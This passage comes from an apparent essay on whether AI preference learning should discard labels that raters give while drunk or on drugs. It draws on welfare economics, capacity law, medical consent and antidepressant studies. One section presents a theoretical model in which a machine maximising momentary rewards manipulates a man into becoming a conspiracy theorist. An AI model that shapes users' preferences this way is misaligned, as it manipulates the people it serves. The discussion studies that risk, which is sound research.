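|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual for the person? | No, his sober answers are | Yes | No, he is a cautious man |
| A misunderstanding? | Only if he misread the question | Probably not | Only if he was wrong about the job |
| Rejected on reflection? | Perhaps not, even if he wishes he drank less | Perhaps not | Yes, at present |
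| Bad for the person? | The drinking probably is, but the answers need not be | It depends on her colleagues | Nobody knows how the job would have gone |

A breath test would remove almost all of Viktor's answers, even though they are usual for him. Mina's case depends on the exact threshold. By the standard formula, a typical 60 kg woman would be at about 0.07% an hour after two standard drinks, so a limit of 0.08% would keep Mina's frank opinions but a limit of 0.05% would delete them. Both limits were chosen for reasons unrelated to frankness.

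For Paul, the answer depends on when we ask. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as how much a person still supports what happened, judged by their preferences at the end of some period. Paul may have been relieved a month after he refused the job, may regret refusing it now, and may be grateful at seventy. The paper uses a single end date for simplicity, and mentions that one could instead require endorsement over a longer window.

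Whether a choice is unrepresentative could also depend on why the person changed their mind. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) finds that people's moral preferences can be unstable over time, and separates "legitimate" changes, which a machine should follow, from "illegitimate" ones, which it might ignore. A change that comes from thinking the matter through has a better claim to be followed than one that comes from no longer considering all the information. To tell them apart, a developer has to understand what caused the change, which can't be learned from a date or a breath reading.

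Whether a choice is bad for someone depends on what makes a life go well, and philosophers disagree about that. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) describes three families of theories. In the first, people are well off if they have certain experiences, such as pleasure; in the second, if they get what they prefer; and in the third, if they have certain goods, such as health and friendship, whatever they feel or prefer. A choice can be bad for someone and still show accurately what they want. Viktor's fifth beer harms his liver, but he does want it, and a machine could learn that he wants it without ordering him another.

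### Conditions of choosing and conditions of experience

Economists face a similar problem when people choose differently among the same options. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe each choice situation as a pair, (X, d), where X is the set of options and d is the ancillary condition. An ancillary condition is a feature of the circumstances that may affect the choice but not how good the options are, such as the order of a list or an irrelevant number the person has just seen.

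The welfare-relevant domain is the set of situations from which we take guidance about what is good for the person. Pruning means removing a situation from this domain. An exclusion rule for alcohol prunes every situation in which d is "drunk", whatever the options are.

However, drunkenness may not always be an ancillary condition. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as a state that matters to welfare. A sandwich is worth more to a hungry person, so someone who wants one only when hungry is being consistent. To tell ancillary conditions from those that matter to welfare, they suggest imagining that somebody else makes the decision. A condition that changes with the chooser belongs to the act of choosing. A car's colour stays the same whoever picks the car, so it belongs to the experience of having it.

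By this test, drunkenness can be either kind. Suppose Ana has a blood alcohol level of 0.08% and is deciding whether to go dancing tonight. If a sober friend decided for her, Ana would still be drunk on the dance floor, and she might enjoy dancing more because she is drunk. Her drunkenness then works like hunger, and she can coherently want to dance when drunk but stay at home when sober. But if she is deciding tonight about a dance class next Sunday morning, she will presumably be sober when she gets there, so her drunkenness affects only how she chooses.

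Hunger also has both roles. In a 2016 article, Bernheim discusses a man who orders lunch a week ahead and chooses differently depending on whether he is hungry or has just eaten. Bernheim treats the time of ordering as a "decision frame", a later term that means much the same as "ancillary condition". If one said instead that the man cares about when he orders as well as what he eats, his orders would not show which lunch is better for him when somebody else does the ordering.

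Most preference labels resemble the lunch that the man orders in advance. A drunk rater who compares two answers about tax law is helping to train a model that other people, most of them sober, will use months later. The rater's drunkenness is clearly ancillary. But when a drunk user picks music for a party, those choices may be the best evidence of what that person enjoys at parties. A filter that treats both kinds of label alike would delete some evidence it should keep.

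### When neither option wins

Even if drunkenness is ancillary, we still don't know whether to follow the drunk choice or the sober one. Bernheim and Rangel propose keeping both and accepting that some comparisons have no answer. They call x *unambiguously chosen* over y, written x P\* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available, in any situation in the welfare-relevant domain.

In the simplified version of Ana's case, she sometimes stays at home (A) when she could go dancing (B), and sometimes goes dancing when she could stay at home, so neither option beats the other. Suppose there is also option C, spending the evening on her tax return, which she never picks in either state if A or B is available. Then both A and B beat C. A machine that used this rule would not suggest the tax return, but it could not determine whether Ana should go out.

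Bernheim and Rangel prove that this can amount to treating one person as several. If the person faces the same menus in every condition and chooses consistently within each, then x ranks above y exactly when each condition's "self" prefers x. This doesn't require believing that Ana really has separate sober and drunk selves.

With amounts of money, the rule gives a range. Suppose that to wait a week for their money, a person wants €11 extra after drinking and €8 extra when sober, roughly the averages in the Milan experiment. Both answers imply that €12 is worth the wait and €7 is not, but they conflict on amounts between €8 and €11. Deleting the drunk answer would give a precise figure of €8, but the developer would have learned nothing new about the person.

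The unambiguous choice relation never produces a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, however erratic the person is. Bernheim also shows that it is the only relation that has no cycles, matches the person's choices whenever they are unanimous, and never implies that a choice within the welfare-relevant domain could be improved on. Someone who thinks drunk choices deserve some weight, but less than sober ones, would reject the last of these requirements, because they would sometimes want to overrule a drunk choice without deleting it.

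The word "never" also makes the rule hard to apply to real data. In her original hundred answers, Ana sometimes picks B even when sober, so A would not beat B even after a developer deleted every drunk answer. One careless click could have the same effect. A developer would therefore have to estimate what Ana tends to choose in each state, allowing for random error, before applying the rule. Bernheim accepts that the rule may not settle much when inconsistency is widespread. He thinks this reflects how little we know, and that anyone who wants a sharper answer should look for better evidence about which choices to count.

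### Reasons for pruning

Pruning can settle a conflict in either direction. A beats B if the developer removes the drunk choices, and the ranking reverses if they remove the sober ones instead. The developer therefore needs a reason for pruning that does not depend on which result they prefer, and Bernheim and Rangel consider several.

One option is to follow what the person usually does and ignore the exceptions. They see two problems with this. First, different ways of counting can give different answers. Viktor is sober for most of his waking hours but drunk when he gives most of his labels. Second, someone may decide best in a rare condition, for example if they usually misunderstand their options unless somebody presents them in a particular way. Mina's two glasses might be such a condition when she answers questions about her colleagues' plans.

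Letting people decide for themselves which of their choices should count is more appealing, but their answer may depend on the state they are in when asked. Ana might favour her sober choices when sober and her drunk ones when drunk. Bernheim and Rangel make the same point about time. Suppose someone would choose one thing a day ahead and another when the moment arrives. If we ask them in advance which choice to respect, they are again judging from a distance, so their answer cannot neutrally settle whether distance improves judgement. Asking which of their answers to that question should count would raise the same problem again, with no natural place to stop.

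Bernheim and Rangel do accept evidence that a person failed to take in the options. In their example, someone chooses x after hearing the alternatives described, but y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, we have a reason to trust the first choice. We would have a similar reason if an eye specialist certified that the person was blind or a brain scan showed damage to the visual circuits. This evidence bears on whether the person understood the choice, but it does not show that x is better than y, and Bernheim and Rangel do not allow brain evidence to replace choices as the guide to welfare. They add in a footnote that evidence of an impairment could also matter if it stops people from doing what they intend, as when someone's hands shake so much that they press the wrong button.

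A reading of 0.08% makes a misunderstanding more likely, but how much more likely depends on the question. A drunk person could easily miss a dangerous dose in the middle of a long medical answer, but would probably understand a choice between dancing and staying at home. The arithmetic results from Arkansas suggest that people may still be able to handle even fairly demanding questions after a moderate amount of alcohol.

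When firm evidence about these questions is missing, as it often will be, Bernheim and Rangel suggest classifying a situation as "provisionally suspect" if reasonable people agree that it is a bad one for clear thinking, and then checking how much the conclusions change when choices made in it are left out. A developer could do this by training one reward model with the answers people gave while drunk and another without them. If the two models give similar scores on medical questions but different scores on questions about parties, the developer doesn't need to decide whether to exclude the drunk medical answers and can look for evidence about the party questions. This is more work than deleting every answer given above 0.08%, but it shows which conclusions depend on the deletion.

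### Mistakes, regret and addiction

Many economists would say that a choice is a mistake if it goes against the person's true preferences. Bernheim warns that this can easily become circular, because we infer true preferences from the choices that aren't mistakes, but we need to know those preferences to tell which choices are mistakes. A developer reasons in this circle if they learn Ana's "real" values from her sober answers and then call her drunk answers errors because they differ.

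Under Bernheim's own definition, a person makes a mistake if they misunderstand their options in a way that conflicts with information available to them, and would be willing to choose something else from the same options once the misunderstanding is gone. In his example, a woman chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She has looked inside both, but now wrongly remembers that the yellow box contains bananas, her favourite, so she picks it. This is a mistake only if she prefers apples to pears. If she prefers pears, she would have picked the yellow box even if she had remembered correctly.

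Ana's choice of the chatbot answer with the dangerous dose fits this definition if she switches when someone points out the dose. Her choice to go dancing probably does not. She knows what dancing involves, and alcohol may simply change how much her tiredness, her shyness and the music matter to her. Bernheim thinks people weigh the different parts of their experience only when they have to, and that the weights can depend on the circumstances. He doubts that they have a complete set of preferences to consult when they choose. If he is right, Ana can weigh the same evening differently at 7 p.m. and at midnight without making a mistake either time. His account could therefore justify deleting particular drunk answers, but not all the answers from an evening.

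Regret is weak evidence that someone misunderstood a choice, because it can also come from a change of mind. If the woman opens the yellow box and says, "I wish I had picked the red one," she may have misremembered what was in it, or she may now want something different. If she says, "I forgot there were pears in here," we know that she misunderstood. Bernheim argues that relying on regret alone arbitrarily favours the later point of view over the earlier one. Paul made a mistake in this sense if he turned down the job because he thought it was for five years when the contract said one. If he understood the offer and has since come to value adventure more, his views have changed, but he did not make this kind of mistake.

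Similarly, Bernheim questions economists' habit of treating a person's patient, far-sighted choices as the true ones. One could instead think that people are happiest living in the moment and tend to over-intellectualise decisions about the future. He mentions the saying that nobody on their deathbed wishes they had spent more time at the office. This is a useful warning against assuming that the cautious choice needs no defence, though it doesn't prove that Paul should have taken the job.

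Addiction is a possible counterexample, because doctors agree that it is a problem and not just another way of weighing things up. Bernheim accepts this consensus, but thinks it rests on evidence specific to addiction. In earlier work, he and Rangel pointed to research on a dopamine system that learns which cues predict rewards. Addictive substances make this system exaggerate the link between cue and reward, so an addicted person who sees a bottle chooses based on a distorted forecast of how rewarding the drink will be. Bernheim and Rangel would set aside choices made in the presence of such cues and rely on others, such as commitments made in advance.

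This argument doesn't extend to everything an addicted person chooses. If Viktor is addicted to alcohol, it casts doubt on his choice to open the first bottle at six o'clock, but excluding his opinions about films at nine would need a separate argument. A breath test could also miss the choice for which this evidence is strongest, because Viktor may have no alcohol in his breath when he opens that first bottle.

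### Is there a rational person inside?

Some critics think this kind of economics invents a person who doesn't exist. Robert Sugden and others call this person an "inner rational agent", who has consistent and well-informed preferences but is trapped inside someone who makes errors. Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue that Bernheim and Rangel's approach also relies on such an agent.

Fumagalli presents the objection as a dilemma. If the well-informed preferences are supposed to be real attitudes, psychology gives us no general reason to think people have them. If they are only the preferences someone would have under other conditions, they may reveal little about what is good for the actual person. Someone with a very different brain might want very different things, and it is not obvious why Ana should care what that person wants.

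Fumagalli replies that economists do not need the inner agent. They can specify conditions, such as accurate information and reasonable consistency, and check which preferences meet them without a theory of the psychological process behind those preferences. Bernheim and Rangel's method, for example, does not define mistakes as departures from hidden preferences, and it leaves a conflict unresolved unless there is evidence of a misunderstanding. Fumagalli also argues that these conditions matter for people's welfare. People who are badly informed often miss their own goals, and people whose preferences run in a circle can be led through a series of trades in which they are certain to lose.

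This is a good defence of Bernheim and Rangel, largely because they are willing to leave questions unanswered. It is less helpful to a developer who deletes every drunk answer, because that developer treats sober Ana as the rational agent inside drunk Ana. Sober Ana does at least exist, and anyone can ask her what she wants. But if she understands a question equally well in both states, the developer can't prefer her sober answer because it is better informed. The bar experiment suggests that sober answers may not be more consistent either.

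Fumagalli's reply also leaves room for doubt about whether people always benefit from getting what they want. He quotes the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who thinks that finding out what people would prefer if they were well informed is different from finding out what is good for them. Fumagalli defends the link between the two, but accepts that philosophers and economists disagree about particular cases.

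### Which self should a machine serve?

Bernheim and Rangel take a person's choices as given, but a machine may be able to change them. Micah Carroll and colleagues model this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* by giving a person a different reward function in each cognitive state. A cognitive state includes the person's beliefs and emotions as well as their preferences. Each reward function can score any action, including actions the machine takes when the person is in another state. The situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no single way for the machine to behave is best according to all the reward functions.

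In one of their examples, a machine can show a man conspiracy theories. At first he values being left alone at 10 and seeing this material at −100. Seeing it makes him a conspiracy theorist, who values it at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the machine adds up his judgements as he makes them, it will convert him, because showing him the material three times in a row scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone all three times scores only 30.

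Another example has the same numbers. A tired woman is on the sofa with her phone, and an artificial personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged, but once she has exercised she is full of energy and glad she was nudged. Many people will object to what happens to the man and be more comfortable with what happens to the woman. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, no formula that uses only the reward functions and how they change can treat them differently. Ana's friends disagree in a similar way. One thinks alcohol affects her the way the conspiracy theories affect the man, and the other thinks it affects her the way exercise affects the woman.

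Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts, and find a problem with each:

| Whose judgement counts | Problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The machine may turn the person into someone easier to please |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections to being changed count for nothing |
| The person at the start | The machine may prevent legitimate changes of mind |
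| The person as they would have been without the machine | It gives up on helping the person improve beyond that, and harmful influence is still possible |
| The person at each moment, if the machine leaves their development unchanged | The machine may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person right now, ignoring the future | The machine is less capable and may still use clickbait |
| One chosen version of the person | Somebody has to choose the version |
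| Every version, each with a veto on being worse off than if the machine did nothing | The machine may again be able to do almost nothing |

An exclusion rule for alcohol is close to choosing the sober version of the person. Carroll and colleagues do not object to this if the chosen version leads to good behaviour, but they think it is hard to choose well in complicated settings. Giving every version a veto resembles the unambiguous choice relation and, like it, may leave the machine with no permitted action when the versions disagree strongly.

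Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person has a single true reward function that would let us avoid the problem, and think that we could not find it in practice even if it existed. We would need either a complete account of human bias or answers from people who are fully informed, calm and impartial, an ideal that nobody reaches and that even a sober rater is far from. Carroll and colleagues also leave open whether passing states should count as changes in a person's preferences. Someone who has just eaten breakfast does not want another one, but it would be odd to say that their values have changed.

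Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic that it may be possible to build machines that make acceptable compromises when a person's wishes change. People usually manage to do this for their friends without having a theory of which self counts.

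## From detecting a state to judging a choice: capacity and consent

Friends can judge Ana's evenings one at a time. A developer who writes an exclusion rule has to decide about all of them in advance, and needs an argument like this:

1. A breath reading of 0.08% shows that Ana is intoxicated.
2. Intoxication changed her choice.
3. A choice that intoxication has changed does not express the person's values.
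4. Therefore, the machine should not learn from the choice.

Better measurement can help show that Ana is intoxicated, and experiments can help show that intoxication changed her choice. Neither kind of evidence bears on whether the changed choice expresses her values, so her two friends can accept all of it and still disagree about dancing.

The premise about values sounds plausible for alcohol. It sounds much less plausible for other states that a blood test can detect.

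### When a drug changes a choice for the better

Suppose Ruth has a bad back and turns down a friend's dinner invitation because sitting hurts. An hour after taking codeine, she rings back and accepts. Most people would say that she wanted to see her friend all along and the pain stopped her. A blood test would detect the drug, and a few weeks of similar evenings would show that it changes her answers. A machine that assumes drug-altered choices never express a person's values would therefore ignore her acceptance and learn from her refusal that she prefers to eat alone.

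One could sensibly reply that the pain was the real disturbance and codeine returned Ruth to normal. But this relies on a reference state, a baseline for judging whether another condition is a departure, and the blood test does not supply one. If Ruth has been in pain for ten years, pain is her usual state.

*High-Risk Patient Refusals in the Prehospital Setting* (McNeilly, Maggiore and colleagues, 2025) discusses patients with low blood sugar or an opioid overdose who recover quickly after an ambulance crew gives them glucose or naloxone, which blocks opioids. Some then refuse to go to hospital. If a patient has regained the ability to decide, even briefly, the crew must respect the refusal. It still counts as the patient's own decision, even though the patient could make it only because of a substance the crew had just given.

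A defender of the exclusion rule can narrow the premise to states that impair people. Codeine for pain and glucose for low blood sugar are then less of a problem for the rule, but ordinary emotions are more of one. In *Sober Thoughts on Drunken Consent*, the philosopher Samuel Director cites an experiment conducted after the September 11, 2001 attacks. A national sample of Americans read either a frightening news story about anthrax or an infuriating one about people celebrating the attacks. The angry readers saw less risk than the frightened ones, even on matters unrelated to terrorism, and they favoured harsher policies against suspected terrorists. Yet few people would conclude that an angry voter's opinions are not the voter's own.

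"Impairment" also covers two changes that have different implications for a machine. In *Intoxication, Recklessness, and Negligence* (Yaffe, 2012), which is about criminal law, the value a person gives to an act that affects others is roughly:

value = (benefit to self × its probability) + a × s × (effect on others × its probability)

Here a is how much the person notices the effect on others, from 0 to 1, and s is how much they care about it, where 1 means as much as they care about themselves.

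Suppose turning up the music is worth 10 to Ana and −15 to her neighbours, and both effects are certain. When sober, she notices the neighbours fully (a = 1) and cares about them a good deal (s = 0.8), so the value of turning it up is 10 − 12 = −2 and she leaves the volume alone. At a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08%, she turns it up. She may have become less aware of the neighbours (a = 0.5), or she may still notice them fully but care less about them (s = 0.4). In either case, the value is 10 − 6 = 4.

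If Ana forgot about the neighbours, her choice is poor evidence of how much she cares about them, and a developer has a good reason to discard it. If she cared less about them that evening, the choice is accurate evidence of what she wanted at the time. As Yaffe notes, a completely selfish person acts just like someone who doesn't notice other people. Yaffe leaves the question of which intoxicants change how much people care to experiments. When a drinker becomes affectionate, he sees no good reason to prefer the common assumption that the feelings were there all along to the idea that alcohol makes the drinker care more for a few hours.

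### Status and function

Doctors and lawyers have to make a similar judgement whenever a drunk person refuses treatment or agrees to something. They can use a status test, which treats everyone in a certain condition as unable to decide, or a functional test, which assesses whether this person can understand and weigh this decision. The University of Tulsa used a status test in a policy that Director quotes: "An intoxicated person cannot give consent." An exclusion rule with a threshold of 0.08% is also a status test.

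The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, mostly uses function. A person lacks capacity for a decision if, at the time, an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain makes them unable to do any one of four things:

- understand the relevant information, including the foreseeable consequences of each option
- retain that information
- use or weigh it in making the decision
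- communicate the decision.

The impairment can be temporary, so drunkenness may qualify. But everyone must assume that a person has capacity until someone shows otherwise on the balance of probabilities, and must first take all practicable steps to help the person decide. Someone who can follow a simpler explanation counts as able to understand. Nobody may infer a lack of capacity merely from a person's appearance, or from a condition that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions. (Parliament did keep a status rule for age, since most powers under the Act do not apply to people under 16.)

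The Act also forbids treating people as unable to decide "merely because" they make an unwise decision. According to the official *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* (2005), people with the necessary ability have a right to make irrational or eccentric decisions.

Judging Ana's answers this way would give much the same results as using Bernheim's definition of a mistake. If she missed the dangerous dose, the developer would show her a clearer version and use her new answer. Her choice to go dancing would stand, even if one of her friends thinks it is foolish. The rule on unwise decisions would also stop a developer who dislikes a choice from using the breath reading as an excuse to delete it.

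Capacity and values are still different things. In law, capacity determines who gets to decide, and a person who has it can decide against values they have held for years. People without capacity also have values, and the Act requires anyone deciding for them to consider their past and present wishes and feelings, and the beliefs and values that would probably influence them if they had capacity. The decision-maker must also consider whether and when the person is likely to regain capacity. A doctor with a very drunk patient might therefore postpone a decision until the morning, if that is safe, but should still pay attention to what the patient wants now, which is evidence that an exclusion rule discards.

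### Drunk patients

American doctors similarly assess whether patients can understand the information, appreciate how it applies to them, reason about it and express a choice. McNeilly and colleagues suggest asking patients who refuse an ambulance what could happen if they decline and which factors matter most to them.

Their guidance is that no laboratory value settles whether someone is intoxicated, and that people who have been drinking may still have capacity. Patients with a high tolerance may be able to decide despite a high BAC. In a dependent drinker, a low BAC can bring on severe withdrawal and delirium, which may impair capacity more than a higher BAC would. Viktor, who drinks every evening, might understand a question at 0.12% but be confused after two days without a drink. Excluding his data by breath test would then remove the answers he gave when he understood the question and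 keep the ones he gave while confused.

The American College of Emergency Physicians' *Psychiatric patient care in the ED* (2014) similarly recommends basing the assessment of intoxicated psychiatric patients on their cognitive abilities rather than a specific blood alcohol level. The recommendation is Level C, the weakest grade, and rests on expert consensus and pre-2005 research.

A person can also have capacity for one decision while lacking it for another. Kane, Broderick and colleagues (2024), in *Shades of grey*, describe a 2014 English case about a young woman with anorexia who drank heavily. The experts thought she could make decisions about alcohol but not about treatment for her anorexia. In another case, the judge worried that the court might end up treating "most addicts" as incapable. Kane and colleagues conclude that only a functional assessment can determine whether someone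 can make a specific decision at a specific time, and they advise doctors to treat withdrawal fully before assessing capacity.

Some philosophers think addiction undermines capacity more directly. Kane and colleagues cite Louis Charland, who argues that people addicted to heroin cannot validly agree to a prescription for it because compulsion has given them "pathological values". Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu reply that addictive desires are unusually strong but otherwise ordinary desires for pleasure, and that only an irresistible desire would take away a person's autonomy. Charland does try to defend the premise about values, which a blood test cannot support. But his argument, like Bernheim and Rangel's account of addiction, concerns only decisions about the drug.

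Functional tests are hard to carry out. In *Ethical challenges experienced by prehospital emergency personnel*, an ambulance worker describes patients who are almost too drunk to look after themselves and might fall down the stairs as soon as the crew leaves. In *A brief assessment of capacity to consent instrument*, Martel, Klein and colleagues (2018) tried a short questionnaire on acutely intoxicated patients at a busy American hospital to see how far alcohol affects the capacity to consent to research. Marc Martel concludes in Relias Media's *Can Intoxicated Patients Provide Informed Consent for Research?* that doctors have no reliable way to assess capacity in such patients. Fluent speech can also mislead an assessor. Kane and colleagues report that people with alcohol-related brain damage often talk well enough to hide serious problems with planning and memory.

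When doubt remains, McNeilly and colleagues advise crews to do what they believe is in the patient's best interest, which can mean holding the patient against their will. This is harsh, but mistakenly leaving someone at home can kill them. A wrong preference label rarely does such serious harm, so developers have less reason to resolve doubtful cases against the person.

### Why drivers get a fixed limit

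Police could also judge drivers by function. Many American officers use the Standardised Field Sobriety Test, in which drivers walk and turn, stand on one leg and have their eye movements checked. According to Smith and colleagues, the test requires considerable training and is about 60% to 90% accurate at sorting people above and below a BAC of 0.08%. One study included many very drunk drivers, and a reanalysis that allowed for this put the accuracy near the limit at only 30% to 60%. A more thorough procedure for detecting drugs takes about 100 hours to learn.

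A fixed limit on blood alcohol is much easier to enforce than a judgment about each driver. Its purpose is to prevent crashes, so a legislature can set it without knowing whether anyone's wish to drive home is authentic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people over the limit want to drive home one night and that five of them, whom nobody can identify in advance, would cause a serious crash. If everyone obeys the limit, 995 people take a taxi unnecessarily and the five crashes don't happen. A breath test takes a few minutes, drivers can learn the limit before they order a drink, and persuasive drivers can't talk their way out of it. Because lives are at stake, these advantages justify many errors about individual drivers.

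### Drunken consent

English judges have refused to set a similar limit for sexual consent. In *R v Bree* (2007), the Court of Appeal quashed a man's rape conviction because the trial judge had not properly explained to the jury how heavy drinking affects the capacity to consent. The court held that a person who has temporarily lost the capacity to choose through drink is not consenting, and that this can happen well before they become unconscious. Someone who has drunk a great deal but can still choose does consent if they agree, even if drink lowered their inhibitions or they later regret it.

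The Court of Appeal thought it unrealistic to create a "grid system" that would tie capacity to consent to an amount of alcohol, because the ability to cope with drink varies from person to person and from day to day. An expert had estimated the complainant's BAC at 0.06%, but the calculation could not account for her severe vomiting. A threshold of 0.08% would have classed her as able to consent without any inquiry into her condition.

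The functional approach leaves a lot for the jury to decide. Cowan (2008), in *The Trouble with Drink*, argues that legislation should be clearer about capacity and that courts need more detailed guidance.

Director argues that some drunken consent is morally valid, focusing on adults who are clearly impaired but can still reason at a basic level and communicate what they want. Director goes through the features of drunkenness that might invalidate their consent and finds each in choices that we normally accept. For example, people who regret buying a house still agreed to buy it, and people who eat a biscuit against their better judgement still chose to eat it. In another example, a committed vegetarian gets drunk, smells hamburgers on a friend's grill and asks for one. Director argues that the friend does not violate her consent by giving her one. Director thinks consent is usually valid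 if the person understands what she is agreeing to and what might follow, and nobody has coerced or deceived her.

Even if this is right, a machine may still have reason to treat drunk and sober choices differently. The vegetarian's request makes it acceptable to give her a burger, but the request is better evidence of hunger than of her moral views, so a machine would be wrong to infer that she no longer objects to killing animals.

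Director also uses an argument from the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd. If someone gets drunk and damages your property, we make them pay for it. Hurd thinks this is fair only if drunk people can still reason about their obligations, in which case they can also reason about whether to consent. But the law's treatment of drunk defendants has another basis. Yaffe explains that American courts usually treat a voluntarily drunk person who overlooked a risk as if they had knowingly taken it, but not if someone else secretly spiked their drinks. The person's ability to reason could be the same in both cases. The difference is the earlier decision to drink, which cannot show that the person was thinking clearly later.

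Another philosopher, Nicholas Dixon, argues that a sober person who cannot be confident that a drunk partner's consent is valid should decline sex, because having sex without valid consent violates the partner's rights, which is much worse than leaving a desire unsatisfied. Director objects that this argument would forbid all sex, since nobody can be completely certain of another person's consent. The objection is unconvincing because drunkenness can turn a slight doubt into a serious one, and the couple can usually wait until the next day.

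A developer could use Dixon's reasoning to delete Ana's drunk answers without claiming that they misrepresent her. But the reasoning applies only if learning something false about Ana is far worse than ignoring something true about her, and that is not obvious.

### Drunk contracts

The usual rule in English and American law lets people escape a contract if they were too drunk to understand it and the other side knew this or, in American law, had reason to know it. It is not enough that drinking made them less careful than usual. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia court enforced the sale of a farm for $50,000, which the owner had written out on the back of a restaurant bill after several drinks and later called a joke. The court found that he had been sober enough to understand what he was signing. Gamblers have had little more success. Director describes how a gambler named Hakimoglu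 sued the Trump Taj Mahal casino in the 1990s for letting him keep gambling while he was drunk, and lost.

A contract made by someone who was too drunk to understand it is voidable, so they can cancel it or keep it once they are sober. In *Matthews v Baxter* (1873), an English court held a man to a purchase he had made at an auction when drunk, because he had confirmed it afterwards. Necessities are an exception. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, people who lack the capacity to buy necessary goods must still pay a reasonable price for them.

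These rules partly protect the other party to the agreement. Whether the seller noticed that the buyer was drunk has nothing to do with what the buyer wanted, but it matters in law because people need to be able to rely on agreements. Developers should therefore be careful about using these rules to judge what someone values.

Letting people confirm a choice once they are sober is easier to adopt. For *Evaluation of alcohol intoxication on primary and secondary haemostasis*, researchers in Düsseldorf studied blood clotting in 21 severely drunk hospital patients. The patients or accompanying relatives gave provisional consent. The researchers asked the patients again the next day and deleted the results of any who refused. Some patients let the researchers use the blood already taken but would not give more.

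A developer could store Ana's drunk answers and ask her the next day whether to use them. This would give her control over her data, which is a good reason to do it. But she would be sober when she judged the answers, so her decision would not be a neutral test of which ones express her values.

### Are preference labels more like driving or consent?

Suppose a company collects a million labels on answers about medicine and tax. A fixed BAC limit makes sense here, even if it misjudges some tolerant raters, because the company can't interview every rater and loses little by deleting one session, while a bad label could contribute to harm to other people. The company can choose the limit by giving raters questions with known answers and seeing at what BAC they start to miss dangerous doses, much as a legislature can compare drivers' BACs with crash records. Because the company is only trying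 to avoid mistakes, it doesn't have to claim that drunk choices fail to express people's values.

When a machine learns how Ana likes to spend her evenings, there is nothing like a crash record to check it against, because the developer can't count her errors without already knowing what she values. A driver over the limit can also take a taxi and still get home, but when a developer deletes Ana's answers, she loses her say over her own evenings. Her case is much closer to consent, where courts and doctors try to find out what the particular person can understand.

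A developer could combine the two approaches by using the breath reading as a reason to check a rater's understanding, as doctors do when a patient appears drunk. If Ana's reading is 0.08%, the system might ask her what dose each chatbot answer recommends before it records which one she prefers. If she gets this wrong, it could show her a shorter version, and skip the question if she still doesn't understand. Sober raters misread things too, so the developer might check everyone occasionally. These checks take time, and a few quick questions would miss some impaired people, since even doctors find capacity hard to assess. The checks would probably catch a misreading of the dangerous dose, but they would not help with questions about dancing.

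## Antidepressants and other treatments that may restore a person's agency

Blood tests can detect both antidepressants and alcohol, and both can change what people choose. But many people who recover from depression on medication feel that the drug let them be themselves again. A rule that excluded data from people taking any drug that alters choices would discard what these people said after they recovered, while keeping what they said when they were ill.

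Suppose, with invented numbers, that Nadia becomes depressed in January. A machine asks her 60 times whether she would rather see friends or stay at home, and she picks her friends 12 times (20%). By July she has been taking citalopram, a common antidepressant, for three months. She answers 60 more such questions and picks her friends 42 times (70%). A machine that learned from all 120 answers would estimate that she prefers seeing friends 45% of the time. A machine that dropped the July answers because of the citalopram would estimate 20%. In a Bradley-Terry model, staying at home would then score about 1.4 higher than seeing friends, so the machine would help Nadia avoid them.

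Citalopram is a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor (SSRI). It slows the removal of serotonin, a chemical messenger, from the gaps between nerve cells, so the serotonin acts for longer. People take it every day, so during treatment Nadia has no drug-free evenings to compare with evenings on the drug. Citalopram reaches her blood within hours but usually takes weeks to relieve depression. A blood test would therefore be positive in her first week of treatment, when she is about as depressed as before, and still positive in July.

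A filter based on bodily markers can detect Nadia's treatment but not her depression, which nothing in the blood reliably shows. Carl Elliott, a philosopher who trained as a doctor, told the President's Council on Bioethics in *Happiness and Sadness* (2002) that mental disorders generally have no objective test. Doctors still have none in routine use for depression.

### Harm and a single dose of citalopram

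Much of the evidence that antidepressants affect moral choices comes from healthy volunteers. In an experiment that Bownds (2010) described, Molly Crockett and colleagues compared citalopram with another drug and a placebo. People on citalopram were more likely to say it is wrong to kill one person to save five, but only when the dilemma made the harm emotionally vivid. They were also less likely to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game.

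*How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* discusses the hypothesis that serotonin makes animals and people hold back when they expect something bad. If this is right, someone on citalopram might object to pushing a man off a footbridge because they are slower to act, not because they care more about him.

A later experiment separated these explanations. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, gave 89 healthy volunteers either 30 mg of citalopram or a placebo. The researchers adjusted an electric shock until each volunteer found it mildly painful. Each volunteer then made 172 choices between less money with fewer shocks and more money with more shocks. The volunteer always kept the money, but the shocks would go to the volunteer in some choices and to an anonymous stranger in others. Volunteers sometimes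 had to act to add shocks and sometimes to remove them, so that the researchers could distinguish a general reluctance to act from a dislike of causing pain. At the end, the researchers carried out one of the choices.

They described the choices with a formula. Leaving out an adjustment for loss aversion, the value of switching to the alternative option is:

ΔV = (1 − κ) × Δm − κ × Δs

Here Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and κ measures how much the person minds the shocks. When κ is 0, the person will accept any number of shocks for more money. As κ approaches 1, they will give up more and more money to avoid a single shock. The estimates imply these average prices per shock:

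| Who gets the shock | Placebo | Citalopram |
|---|---|---|
| The person choosing | 35p | 60p |
| A stranger | 44p | 73p |

At 50p per shock, a typical person would accept the offer on placebo but refuse it on citalopram, no matter who received the shocks. Citalopram did not change pain thresholds, so the shocks presumably hurt just as much. The drug's effect on choices was larger in people who received more of it for their body weight.

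This is good evidence of a preference shift (p = 0.009), although mood may explain part of it. People on citalopram felt somewhat more feeble, troubled and incompetent. These changes could have been due to chance, but the effect on choices was only just significant once the researchers controlled for them.

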